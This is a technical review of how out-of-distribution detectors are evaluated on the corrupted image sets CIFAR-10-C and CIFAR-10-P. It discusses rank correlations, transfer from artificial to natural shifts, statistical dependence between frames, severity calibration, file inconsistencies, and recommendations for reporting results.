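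Damaged photographs could differ in a similar way. In the TASTE benchmark, Mahalanobis nearly matches energy on impulse noise (0.72 against 0.73) but scores much lower on rotation (0.61 against 0.74). This could be because rotation pushes images towards the boundaries between classes without moving their features far from the training data.

Combining several networks doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Position* (2026) used disagreement within an ensemble as a score to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from images with Gaussian noise at different severities. The clean and noisy images got very similar scores, and the separation stayed weak even as the noise increased.

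### Does the detector score rise with the strength of the change?

AUROC is not very informative for very small changes, because the detector scores altered and clean images almost the same. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) therefore measured the rank correlation between the strength of a change and the detector's mean confidence. They applied noise, blur, darkening and rotation to the ID test images at many strengths α and computed the mean confidence at each one. The correlation is −1 if confidence falls at every step, 1 if it rises at every step, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

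An earlier version of the work, *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023), gives two reasons for not using the average slope instead. Detectors produce numbers on different scales, so a steeper curve does not mean a better detector, and an average slope can hide the lack of a steady trend.

The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10. CODE is their own detector, which looks for visual patterns typical of each class, such as a bird's wing. Gram checks whether correlations between features stay within the range seen in training. For brightness, α = 1 is the original image and lower values make it darker, so confidence should rise with α.

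| Detector | Noise (should be −1) | Blur (should be −1) | Brightness (should be 1) | Rotation, 0° to 180° (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.22 | −0.88 | 0.98 | −0.55 |
| Energy | −0.62 | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| kNN | −0.36 | −0.88 | 0.99 | −0.46 |
| ViM | −0.78 | −0.83 | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| Mahalanobis | −1.00 | 0.41 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Gram | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| CODE | −0.69 | −0.88 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

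Some detectors' confidence rises when it should fall. Gram's rises steadily as noise increases, and Mahalanobis's tends to rise as blur increases. On average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with signs adjusted so that 1 is ideal, CODE scores highest at 0.75 and ViM second highest at 0.69. MSP scores 0.54 and Mahalanobis 0.20.

Rank correlation ignores the size of each change. A detector whose mean confidence fell steadily from 0.950 to 0.949 would get a perfect −1 but be useless in practice. This weakness may affect the results for blur. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged each pixel with its eight neighbours and varied the width of the weighting from 0 to 10 pixels. At a width of 2, the nine weights already lie between 0.10 and 0.13, so widening the weighting further barely alters the image, but every step still counts equally in the ranking. In the TASTE benchmark, Mahalanobis has an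 AUROC of 0.60 on Gaussian blur, so there it does tend to rank blurred images as less normal than clean ones.

No detector's confidence closely tracks the angle of rotation. On CIFAR-10, confidence peaks again about every 45° between 0° and 180° instead of falling steadily. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the networks may be partly invariant to certain angles. A 90° rotation adds no borders and needs no interpolation, which could also help explain the peak there, but not the one at 45°. Angle is also a doubtful measure of a rotation's strength, since a picture turned 180° can look more natural than one turned 60°.

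## Do results on these sets carry over to images met in use?

The images in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P are only 32 pixels wide, and software made all the alterations to them. Cameras in use take larger photographs with their own faults, so a good result on the two sets may be a poor predictor of how well a detector works in use. Most of the evidence is about classifier accuracy, often on the ImageNet versions of the sets, and not all of it applies to detectors.

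### Artificial damage and natural shifts

Training that helps with artificial noise and fog often does not help with unaltered photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Some conditions used altered images, and others used unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2. Some of the same researchers had helped collect ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

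More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

If a network gets 75% where the curve predicts 70%, its effective robustness, ρ, is 5 points. Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. More training data helped a little, but not reliably. Networks pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs beat the prediction by about 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million other images fell 0.2 points short.

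ImageNetV2 is a hard test for these methods, since there is no obvious reason why practice with blur should help with ordinary new photographs. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, included a natural shift that is closer to the artificial ones. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared error rates on them with error rates on the four blurs in ImageNet-C. All the networks below are ResNet-50s, except that the adversarially trained one comes from earlier work:

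| Training | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights and signals. The two columns rank the methods almost identically, so artificial blur is a good guide to which network handles real blur better, but not to how much better. For example, combining DeepAugment and AugMix removed 20 points of error on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur.

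The same combination lowered the error rate on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Augmentation made little difference on other natural shifts. A network trained on images of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error rate of 27.2% in those countries and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the French error rate to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

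Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R. The combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, although some networks trained on more data reached up to 29.1. The two groups therefore disagree less about the results than about what to conclude from them. Training on altered images can help when the natural shift changes textures or sharpness, but it does little when the shift is to French architecture.

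### Detecting a natural shift

CIFAR-10 has a natural counterpart too. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set with the same ten classes, on which classifiers are consistently less accurate. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, tested whether software can tell the two sets apart. They used a network trained by contrastive learning to measure the similarity k between pairs of images, and computed

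MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are images from CIFAR-10, and Y and Y′ are images from CIFAR-10.1. If both sets came from the same distribution, images would be as similar across the sets as within them, and the result would be zero on average. To allow for chance, the test shuffles all the images into two random groups 500 times and reports a difference if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one.

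| Images from each set | How often the test found a difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 500 | 99.7% |
| 200 | 70.2% |
| 100 | 32.5% |
| 50 | 15.4% |

The test would report a difference about 5% of the time even if there were none, and with 50 images from each set it reports one only somewhat more often. A detector that has to judge each photograph by itself probably has very little evidence to use. By contrast, CovariateFlow can detect even the mildest Gaussian noise in single CIFAR-10 images. A high AUROC on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't show that a detector would notice a change of source like this one, even though the change lowers accuracy.

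Guille-Escuret and colleagues consider the test impractical for most uses because all the images in a set must come from one source. That is less of a problem for someone monitoring a single camera, who can collect several hundred pictures before deciding.

### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, but a training method can follow that rule and still produce images that look much like the corrupted test images. For example, averaging a picture with shifted copies of itself gives something close to motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured how much such resemblances affect results in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021).

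They describe an alteration t by its average effect on a trained network's features,

f(t) = E_x[ z(t(x)) − z(x) ],

where z(x) is the feature vector of image x. The distance from a training method to a corruption is then the distance to the closest alteration that the method produces:

d = min_a ‖ f(a) − E_c[f(c)] ‖.

Here a runs over 100,000 sampled training alterations, and the average is over random versions c of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the minimum over a, rather than an average, because a network can learn from rare examples, which would have little effect on an average. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

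They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations, such as rotation and posterisation. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was an exception.

Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C-bar to find out how much of the progress on CIFAR-10-C depends on such resemblance. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and sparkles, and kept the ten least like the originals. They also matched the difficulty, so a network with standard training makes about as many errors on both sets. The last column below is the mean over nine of the ten corruptions. It leaves out blue noise, which they say is similar in concept to impulse noise and may have been kept because of a weakness in their similarity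 measure.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C-bar error | CIFAR-10-C-bar without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 16.7% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. It beats AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of simple operations, on CIFAR-10-C but not on CIFAR-10-C-bar. When blue noise is removed from CIFAR-10-C-bar, Patch Gaussian loses its advantage over standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement, so the criticism is more serious for Patch Gaussian than for AugMix.

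The new corruptions are not simply harder. On the ImageNet version, networks whose robustness comes from something other than altered training images did not consistently do worse than on ImageNet-C. A small vision transformer's error rate fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on the new set.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between artificial and real damage could also explain the dispute over natural shifts. Robustness should transfer from one to the other when the network represents them similarly, and the studies by Taori and Hendrycks used different natural images.

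They measured only classification errors. For detectors, the bias could be in either direction. Training that makes a network treat a blurred image of a frog like a clean one should help a detector meant to accept blurred images and hurt one meant to flag them. A paper that reports AUROC on CIFAR-10-C should therefore state how its classifier was trained as well as how the detector works.

### Corruptions that count more than once

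CIFAR-10-C has the same 15 main corruptions as ImageNet-C, including three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. None covers part of the picture or rotates it as a whole, although elastic transformation can rotate it slightly. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, criticised this selection after finding that robustness to one kind of noise or blur mostly brings robustness to the others. Their result differs from the earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cited, in which training on one blur transferred poorly. Laugros and colleagues used only five broad classes, which may have made transfer easier.

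They later turned the idea into a number in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). Let R be a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its accuracy on clean images. Network 1 trains on corruption 1, network 2 trains on corruption 2, and a standard network trains on clean images only. The overlap is

O = max{ 0, ½ [ (R₂¹ − R₂ˢ)/(R₂² − R₂ˢ) + (R₁² − R₁ˢ)/(R₁¹ − R₁ˢ) ] },

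where the lower index gives the test corruption and the upper one gives the network, with s for standard. Each fraction is the benefit from training on the other corruption as a share of the benefit from training on the tested one.

For example, in the 2019 results, the standard network's R was 0.61 on defocus blur and 0.74 on glass blur. Training on defocus blur raised both to 0.98, and training on glass blur raised them to 0.96 and 0.98. The overlap is therefore ½ × (0.24/0.24 + 0.35/0.37), or 0.97. By this measure, a benchmark with both blurs tests nearly the same ability twice.

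On ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs and pixelation overlap the most with the rest of the set, and methods designed for robustness gain the most on these eight corruptions. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on them by 22 points, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, but by only 10 on the other seven. Two corruptions from outside the set, a border of one colour around the image and a square that hides part of it, had no overlap with any of the 15. DeepAugment raised the network's corruption error on both, from 53 to 60 for borders and from 63 to 72 for squares.

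A more balanced selection of corruptions predicts natural robustness somewhat better. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlaps and made selections with three corruptions from each category. Across 21 networks, robustness to these selections had an average correlation of 0.75 with robustness on five natural test sets, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C and 0.65 for ImageNet-P.

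ImageNetV2 was an exception, with a correlation of 0.86 for ImageNet-C and 0.79 for the balanced selections. Taori and colleagues found only 0.24 for ImageNet-C, but they used a different measure. Laugros and colleagues compared plain drops in accuracy, so networks that are better at everything can raise the correlation. Taori and colleagues removed the part that standard accuracy predicts, so their lower figure is more relevant to whether a training method adds robustness.

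An average AUROC over CIFAR-10-C gives equally heavy weight to noise and blur. But the useful way to group corruptions may differ between detectors and classifiers. CovariateFlow's log likelihood responds to glass blur as it does to noise, but it tends to be higher for Gaussian-blurred images than for clean ones, so the blurs do not form one group for that detector. Correlations between detectors' results on different corruptions would be a better basis for choosing a balanced set.

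### Damage that a model has already seen

Web images include blurry, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. A training set of hundreds of millions of them probably contains most of the types of damage in CIFAR-10-C, so a model's high accuracy on CIFAR-10-C may reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle new types of damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LAION-C* about LAION, an open collection of web images and captions. They searched it for the names of corruptions and easily found pictures that resemble those in ImageNet-C.

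Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. They sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and used 273 photographs from each. Applying each distortion at five levels gives about 131,000 images. The table shows the accuracy of a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION, before and after further training on the distortions.

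| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small photographs of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the picture and shifts its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
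| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping figures | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The model gets 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right. The last column shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. Li and colleagues do not recommend this further training as a way to make models robust.

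The study tested 58 vision models, and 19 people in a laboratory over 11,400 trials. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best models and the best people did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better than the best person. A few years earlier, people had been much better than models on distorted images. The models still tend to make different mistakes from people, so they seem to reach their answers differently.

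The much lower accuracy of models on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues point out, does not establish that ImageNet-C is too familiar. A distortion can be hard without being new, as when a sticker hides a dog's face from people and models alike. Li and colleagues also set the strongest level of distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be reduced to guessing, so the low accuracy is partly by design. Better evidence comes from the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and spreads of two image sets' features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Researchers could measure the effect of exposure directly by training the same model with and without the damaged web images.

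The objection applies to results from CLIP and other web-trained models, but not to a ResNet-18 trained only on the clean CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on web data and then on CIFAR-10 has two training distributions, so it is also unclear which one a detector should treat as in-distribution. A foggy image of a frog is OOD relative to CIFAR-10 but probably not relative to the web data. If a detector uses features from such a model and accepts the image as in-distribution, the reason may be that the web data included many foggy images.

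### Small images and large ones

In an early version of their project page, Hendrycks and Dietterich offer CIFAR-10-C for quick experiments but warn that improvements on it "may be much less indicative of ImageNet-C improvements". Results from Mintun and colleagues allow a rough check. AugMix cut the error rate by 15.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 8.9 on ImageNet-C, while Patch Gaussian cut it by 10.0 and 8.8. AugMix therefore did clearly better than Patch Gaussian on the small images of CIFAR-10-C but only about as well on the larger images of ImageNet-C. AutoAugment came last of the three on both sets, so part of the ranking did carry over.

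Image size may not be the only cause, since the two tests also used different networks, classes and corruption strengths. But averaging each three-by-three block of pixels, like a one-pixel shift, does affect a small image more than a large one. It can erase a frog's eye in a CIFAR-10 image while barely softening one in a typical ImageNet image.

Rankings of detectors can change with the dataset. DART beat OODD on corrupted ImageNet images but lost to it on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which are as small as those in CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ in other ways, so image size may not explain the reversal, but anyone choosing a detector for full-size photographs should still test it on such photographs.

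### Artificial sequences and real video

CIFAR-10-P changes one thing at a time, whereas the camera, the object and the light can all change between frames of a real video. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) examined which artificial changes are good substitutes for real ones in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. They trained 24 networks on frames from YouTube videos and measured how often each network, having classified one frame correctly, also classified neighbouring frames correctly. They then did the same with artificial changes and computed the correlation between the two measures across networks.

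| Artificial change | Correlation with robustness to video | Role in CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.97 | Main |
| Brightness | 0.93 | Main |
| Contrast | 0.77 | None |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | Main |
| Shot noise | 0.59 | Main |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | Validation |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | None |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | None |

These results support the translation and brightness sequences in CIFAR-10-P much more than the noise sequences. They do not validate the CIFAR-10-P files themselves, because Gu and colleagues translated images by shifting the crop within a larger frame, which leaves no empty border. More accurate networks were also more robust to both translation and video, which raises the correlation between the two kinds of robustness.

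Neighbouring frames can also differ a lot when something moves fast. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues had four experts compare frames with others up to ten frames away, and the experts rejected 19% of the pairs as too different or wrongly labelled. This left 3,139 groups of similar frames in two test sets. A classifier gets credit for a group only if it is right on every frame:

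acc = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max_b 1[ f(b) ≠ yᵢ ],

where b runs over the frames in group i, yᵢ is the correct class and N is the number of groups. The median accuracy across their classifiers was 16 points lower by this measure than on single frames in one set, and 10 points lower in the other.

This is a stricter measure than flip probability. If a classifier is wrong on one frame in the middle of a group of 21, the whole group counts as an error, but the prediction flips only twice in 20 comparisons. The difference matters for a system that has to be right on every frame, such as one in a car.

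Training on corrupted images did not help with the video frames. Shankar and colleagues tested networks each trained on one type of damage, such as Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression. These networks lost 15.6 points of accuracy in the first set, compared with 15.0 for standard training, and 16.6 in the second, compared with 13.2. Adversarial training made networks steadier but less accurate, as it did on CIFAR-10-P. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy on the difficult frames than their accuracy on single frames predicted. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, by an average of 8.5 points in the first set.

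The video studies measured classifiers, but requiring a correct decision on every frame would be demanding for a detector too. With the usual threshold, a detector accepts 95% of single ID images. If it always made the same decision on all 21 frames in a group, it would accept every frame in 95% of ID groups. If its mistakes were independent across frames, that share would be 0.95²¹, or 34%. Real detectors probably fall between these two figures, and an AUROC computed from separate images cannot show where.

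## What can go wrong when the sets are used to test a detector?

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P contain many altered copies of the same 10,000 photographs. Researchers who treat the copies as independent images will report margins of error that are too small. Tests can also go wrong because of how strong the alterations are, which files researchers use and how they choose a detector's settings.

### Many frames from few photographs

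With 30 frames per sequence, each perturbation in CIFAR-10-P provides 300,000 images. They carry much less information than 300,000 independent images would, because a detector that gives one frame of a frog a high score will probably do the same for the next frame.

For N images in groups of m, the variance of an average is

(σ²/N) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of a single value and ρ is the correlation between two values from the same group. The effective number of independent images is therefore

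N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 30 frames per photograph and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 300,000 frames carry about as much information as 12,400 independent images. If the correlation were 1, they would carry only as much information as the 10,000 source photographs.

Suppose a detector flags 30% of the frames. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.16 percentage points, but using the effective number of frames gives 0.81 points, five times as wide. The correlation of 0.8 is only an example, since the actual value depends on the detector and the perturbation. Researchers can estimate it from their own detector scores.

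The frame count also needs checking, because 30 is only an estimate for the stored files. The dimensions of each stored array give the actual count.

CIFAR-10-C has the same problem on a smaller scale, with five versions of each photograph in every file and 95 in the whole set.

Resampling the source photographs gives a margin of error that allows for this. The researcher draws 10,000 photographs at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each photograph drawn includes the clean image and all its altered versions. The researcher computes the AUROC, repeats the draw and the calculation about 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The range also accounts for the uncertainty from the clean images, which does not shrink when the test includes more altered copies.

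Shankar and colleagues dealt with dependent frames in their video tests by counting each group of similar frames once.

### Clean and altered copies of the same photograph

The clean images in these tests are usually the same photographs from which Hendrycks and Dietterich made the altered ones. AUROC ignores this link. Here are invented detector scores for five photographs before and after blurring:

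| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Blurred | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The blurred image has the higher score in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.60. But every blurred image has a higher score than its own original.

A detector in use never sees the clean original, so AUROC is the better measure of whether it can flag individual images. The paired comparison measures whether the detector responds to blur at all. An AUROC close to 0.5 could mean the detector does not respond, or that its response is consistent but small compared with the differences between photographs.

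Pairing also matters when researchers compare two detectors. In the TASTE benchmark, Kozyra and Reinert report an overall AUROC of 0.608 for ViM and 0.606 for Mahalanobis, each with a margin of 0.008. These margins are not enough to calculate the uncertainty in the difference, because if both detectors score the same images, an unusual set of photographs may raise or lower both results together. Computing the difference in AUROC within each resample accounts for this.

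### Clean frames among the OOD images

If the noise sequences in CIFAR-10-P start with the clean image, as those in ImageNet-P do, a test that counts every frame as OOD labels clean images as OOD, and no detector can tell these from the ID images.

Suppose one frame in m is clean and a detector ranks every altered frame above every clean image. Its AUROC is 1 on the altered frames and 0.5 on the clean ones, so the pooled value is

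(1 − 1/m) × 1 + (1/m) × 0.5 = 1 − 1/(2m).

That is 0.983 for 30 frames. Rearranging the average gives the AUROC on the altered frames alone, where A is the pooled value:

A_altered = (mA − 0.5) / (m − 1).

With 30 frames, correcting for clean frames raises a pooled AUROC of 0.97 to 0.986, which is a large change for a detector so close to perfect. The correction barely changes the scores of weak detectors. MSP's AUROC of 0.5069 on Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-P would become 0.5071, so clean frames cannot explain why MSP does so badly there.

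The effect on FPR95 depends on which class is positive. If ID is positive, the threshold accepts 95% of the clean images, including 95% of the clean first frames, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 0.95/30, or 3.2%. If OOD is positive, a perfect detector still has an FPR95 of 0%, because clean frames make up only 3.3% of the OOD set and it can flag the required 95% without flagging any of them.

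Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the first frame of each sequence with the original test image, pixel by pixel, and should leave the frame out of the OOD set if the two are identical. Geometric and weather sequences may also start with a clean image, so the check should cover every file.

### Severities that do not match

The same severity level can mean different amounts of damage for different corruptions. For Gaussian noise, the mean squared change in pixel values is σ², which is 0.010 at severity 5. For contrast, it is (1 − k)² times the variance of the image. At severity 2, where k is 0.5, this is 0.016 for an image with a variance of 0.0625. By this measure, contrast at severity 2 is a bigger change than noise at severity 5.

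However, the size of a corruption's pixel change does not measure its difficulty. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that AlexNet's average error rate ranged from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. A ranking of corruptions by AUROC therefore partly reflects the strengths that the designers chose for them.

Corruptions at the same severity level can differ in difficulty even after careful calibration. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) set the strength of six artificial sensor faults by measuring how much they changed 500 images from each dataset, before testing any model. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the mean squared change grows. The target was about 25 at severity 1 and 12 to 14 at severity 5. The artificial faults were still often harsher than natural corruptions at the same level, and the paper warns against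 treating equal severities as equally difficult.

*AegisBench* (2026) tests software that looks for people in aerial photographs. Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the images to almost the same value, 0.0475 and 0.0489, but on one dataset the same model found 39.1% of the people under one and only 5.8% under the other.

Comparing detectors on the same corruption at the same severity avoids the problem. Comparing different corruptions requires a common scale, such as the classifier's accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the classifier gets 84% of images right with noise at severity 2 and 76% at severity 3, and a detector's AUROC is 0.58 and 0.64 at those severities. Interpolating gives an AUROC of 0.61 at 80% accuracy. If accuracy on fog falls to 80% only at severity 5, the fair comparison is between 0.61 and the detector's AUROC on fog at severity 5.

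Matching by accuracy suits a detector meant to find the classifier's errors. Matching by the size of the pixel change may make more sense for a detector that monitors a camera.

Five fixed levels can also miss part of the range of corruption strengths. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) covered a continuous range instead and found that leaving parts of it out can bias the results.

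The strength of the corruptions may also explain a difference between the two sets. Mitra and colleagues found that noise reduced their cascade's accuracy the most among ordinary corruptions, but blur reduced it the most on CIFAR-10-P. They attribute this to the gradual, frame-by-frame changes in CIFAR-10-P. A simpler explanation is that its noise is much fainter, and their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

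### Images that nobody can recognise

CIFAR-10-C keeps the original labels, so a picture of a frog is still labelled a frog even if it is too damaged for anyone to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), which builds sequences of shifts from CIFAR images, reports that large corruptions make the images impossible to classify, and that accuracy stayed low even when a model was trained on many corrupted examples.

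An altered image can become unrecognisable but keep its original label. How much this matters depends on what the detector should flag. If it should flag every altered image, the label doesn't matter. If it should accept damaged images of known classes, flagging an unrecognisable frog counts as a mistake. If it should flag the classifier's errors, a lucky guess on an unrecognisable image counts as a correct prediction that the detector should accept.

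Human accuracy on CIFAR-10-C would help to identify these images, but no figure appears to have been published. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reports that people averaged 93.9% on the clean test images. It also sorts the 10,000 images into seven levels of difficulty for people, with 7,929 in the largest group and 29 in the smallest. People would therefore misclassify some of the corrupted images even without the corruption.

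Classifier accuracy is a poor substitute for human accuracy. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, found that people's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. A person may therefore easily recognize a noisy image that a network misclassifies.

A classifier's accuracy gives a rough idea of how much information about the class remains in the corrupted images. The high average accuracy at severity 5 after re-estimating batch normalization statistics suggests that most of those images remain informative, although a network may use details that people cannot see. That average includes mild corruptions such as brightness, so it is weak evidence about the worst ones.

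A small human study could fill the gap. Showing people 100 images at each severity of the 15 main corruptions would take 7,500 images. If people got 80% right in one of these groups, the margin of error would be about 8 points, which is precise enough to find the groups where accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Until someone does this, separate results for each severity would at least let readers leave out severity 5.

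### Different files under the same name

Recomputed images can differ from the stored ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend, both because of randomness and because changes in the software that resizes, blurs or compresses images can alter the pixels.

A checksum can confirm that a file is the published one. An MD5 checksum is a 32-character code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel almost certainly changes it. The Hendrycks and Dietterich dataset record lists a code for each of the two archives, and TorchUncertainty, a Python library for measuring uncertainty in neural networks, lists one for every file in CIFAR-10-C. A mismatch does not show how much the images differ, because saving identical pixels in another format also changes the code.

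Researchers who need new corrupted images can make the random choices repeatable. *AegisBench* derives each random seed from the image's identity, the corruption, the severity and one overall setting, so processing the images in a different order produces the same results. Changes in the image-processing software can still alter the images, so it is still worth storing them or recording the software versions.

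Two libraries can load different images from identical files. The CIFAR-10-C loader in pytorch-ood has no severity setting, so its "all" option returns all 19 corruptions at all five levels, or 950,000 images. In TorchUncertainty, "all" covers the same corruptions but at only one severity. The default is severity 1, which gives 190,000 mildly damaged images. Two papers could therefore both claim to use all of CIFAR-10-C and report very different AUROCs for the same detector.

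File compression is another risk. A detector that is sensitive to compression might flag an ImageNet-C image because of its JPEG format rather than the corruption. The same could happen with CIFAR-10-C if someone converted its images to JPEGs but not the clean ones.

A simple control is to put clean images through the same saving, loading and resizing steps as the corrupted ones, then check how well the detector separates them from the clean images used in the test. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is much higher, the detector is responding to the processing.

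### Choosing settings on the test corruptions

Most detectors have settings that someone has to choose, such as the number of neighbours in kNN or the temperature in ODIN. Trying many values on the test corruptions and reporting the best result makes a detector look better than it is.

Chance alone can make the best of several settings score above its true AUROC. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.600, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.004. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will average about 0.607. Tests on the same images have related errors, so the gain from chance would usually be smaller.

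A bigger danger is that the detector's settings will suit only the particular corruptions in the test. In the TASTE benchmark, ODIN did well on contrast and worse than chance on noise, possibly because of its pixel shifts. A researcher who saw those results could reduce the shifts until the average improved, but the new setting might not help with other corruptions.

The validation corruptions are meant to prevent this, but CIFAR-10-C applies them to the same photographs as the main corruptions. A detector tuned on them is therefore tested on new types of corruption, but on photographs already used for tuning. Applying the validation corruptions to held-out training images instead keeps both the corruption types and the photographs separate from the test. Nakai and colleagues follow a similar principle in their study of classifiers. They set aside 20% of the training images for validation,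 and their main methods for choosing a network use no clean test images and no images from CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P.

The validation corruptions also resemble some of the test corruptions. Speckle noise is similar to Gaussian noise, for example, so good results on Gaussian noise may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of corruption. A stricter test would be to tune the detector on noise and blur, then evaluate it on weather and digital corruptions.

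### What to report

Missing details can make a result hard to interpret. Kozyra and Reinert give one AUROC for each corruption, with no breakdown by severity, and define FPR95 without naming the positive class. On CIFAR-10-C, all 95 of their FPR95 values for MSP, energy, ODIN, Mahalanobis and kNN+ are multiples of 0.0002, which suggests they counted false positives among 5,000 images. Many of TASTE's values are not multiples of 0.0002, so its results may come from a different number of images. If so, the comparison between TASTE and the other detectors is not fully paired.

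A study that tests a detector on either set should report:

- which images the detector should flag: every altered image, only new classes, or the classifier's errors
- the corruptions or perturbations, the severities, the source of the files, and for CIFAR-10-P the number of frames and whether any are clean
- the classifier's accuracy for each type at each severity
- the detector's results for each type at each severity, and the images used to choose its settings
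- which class is positive for FPR95
- margins of error from resampling the source photographs
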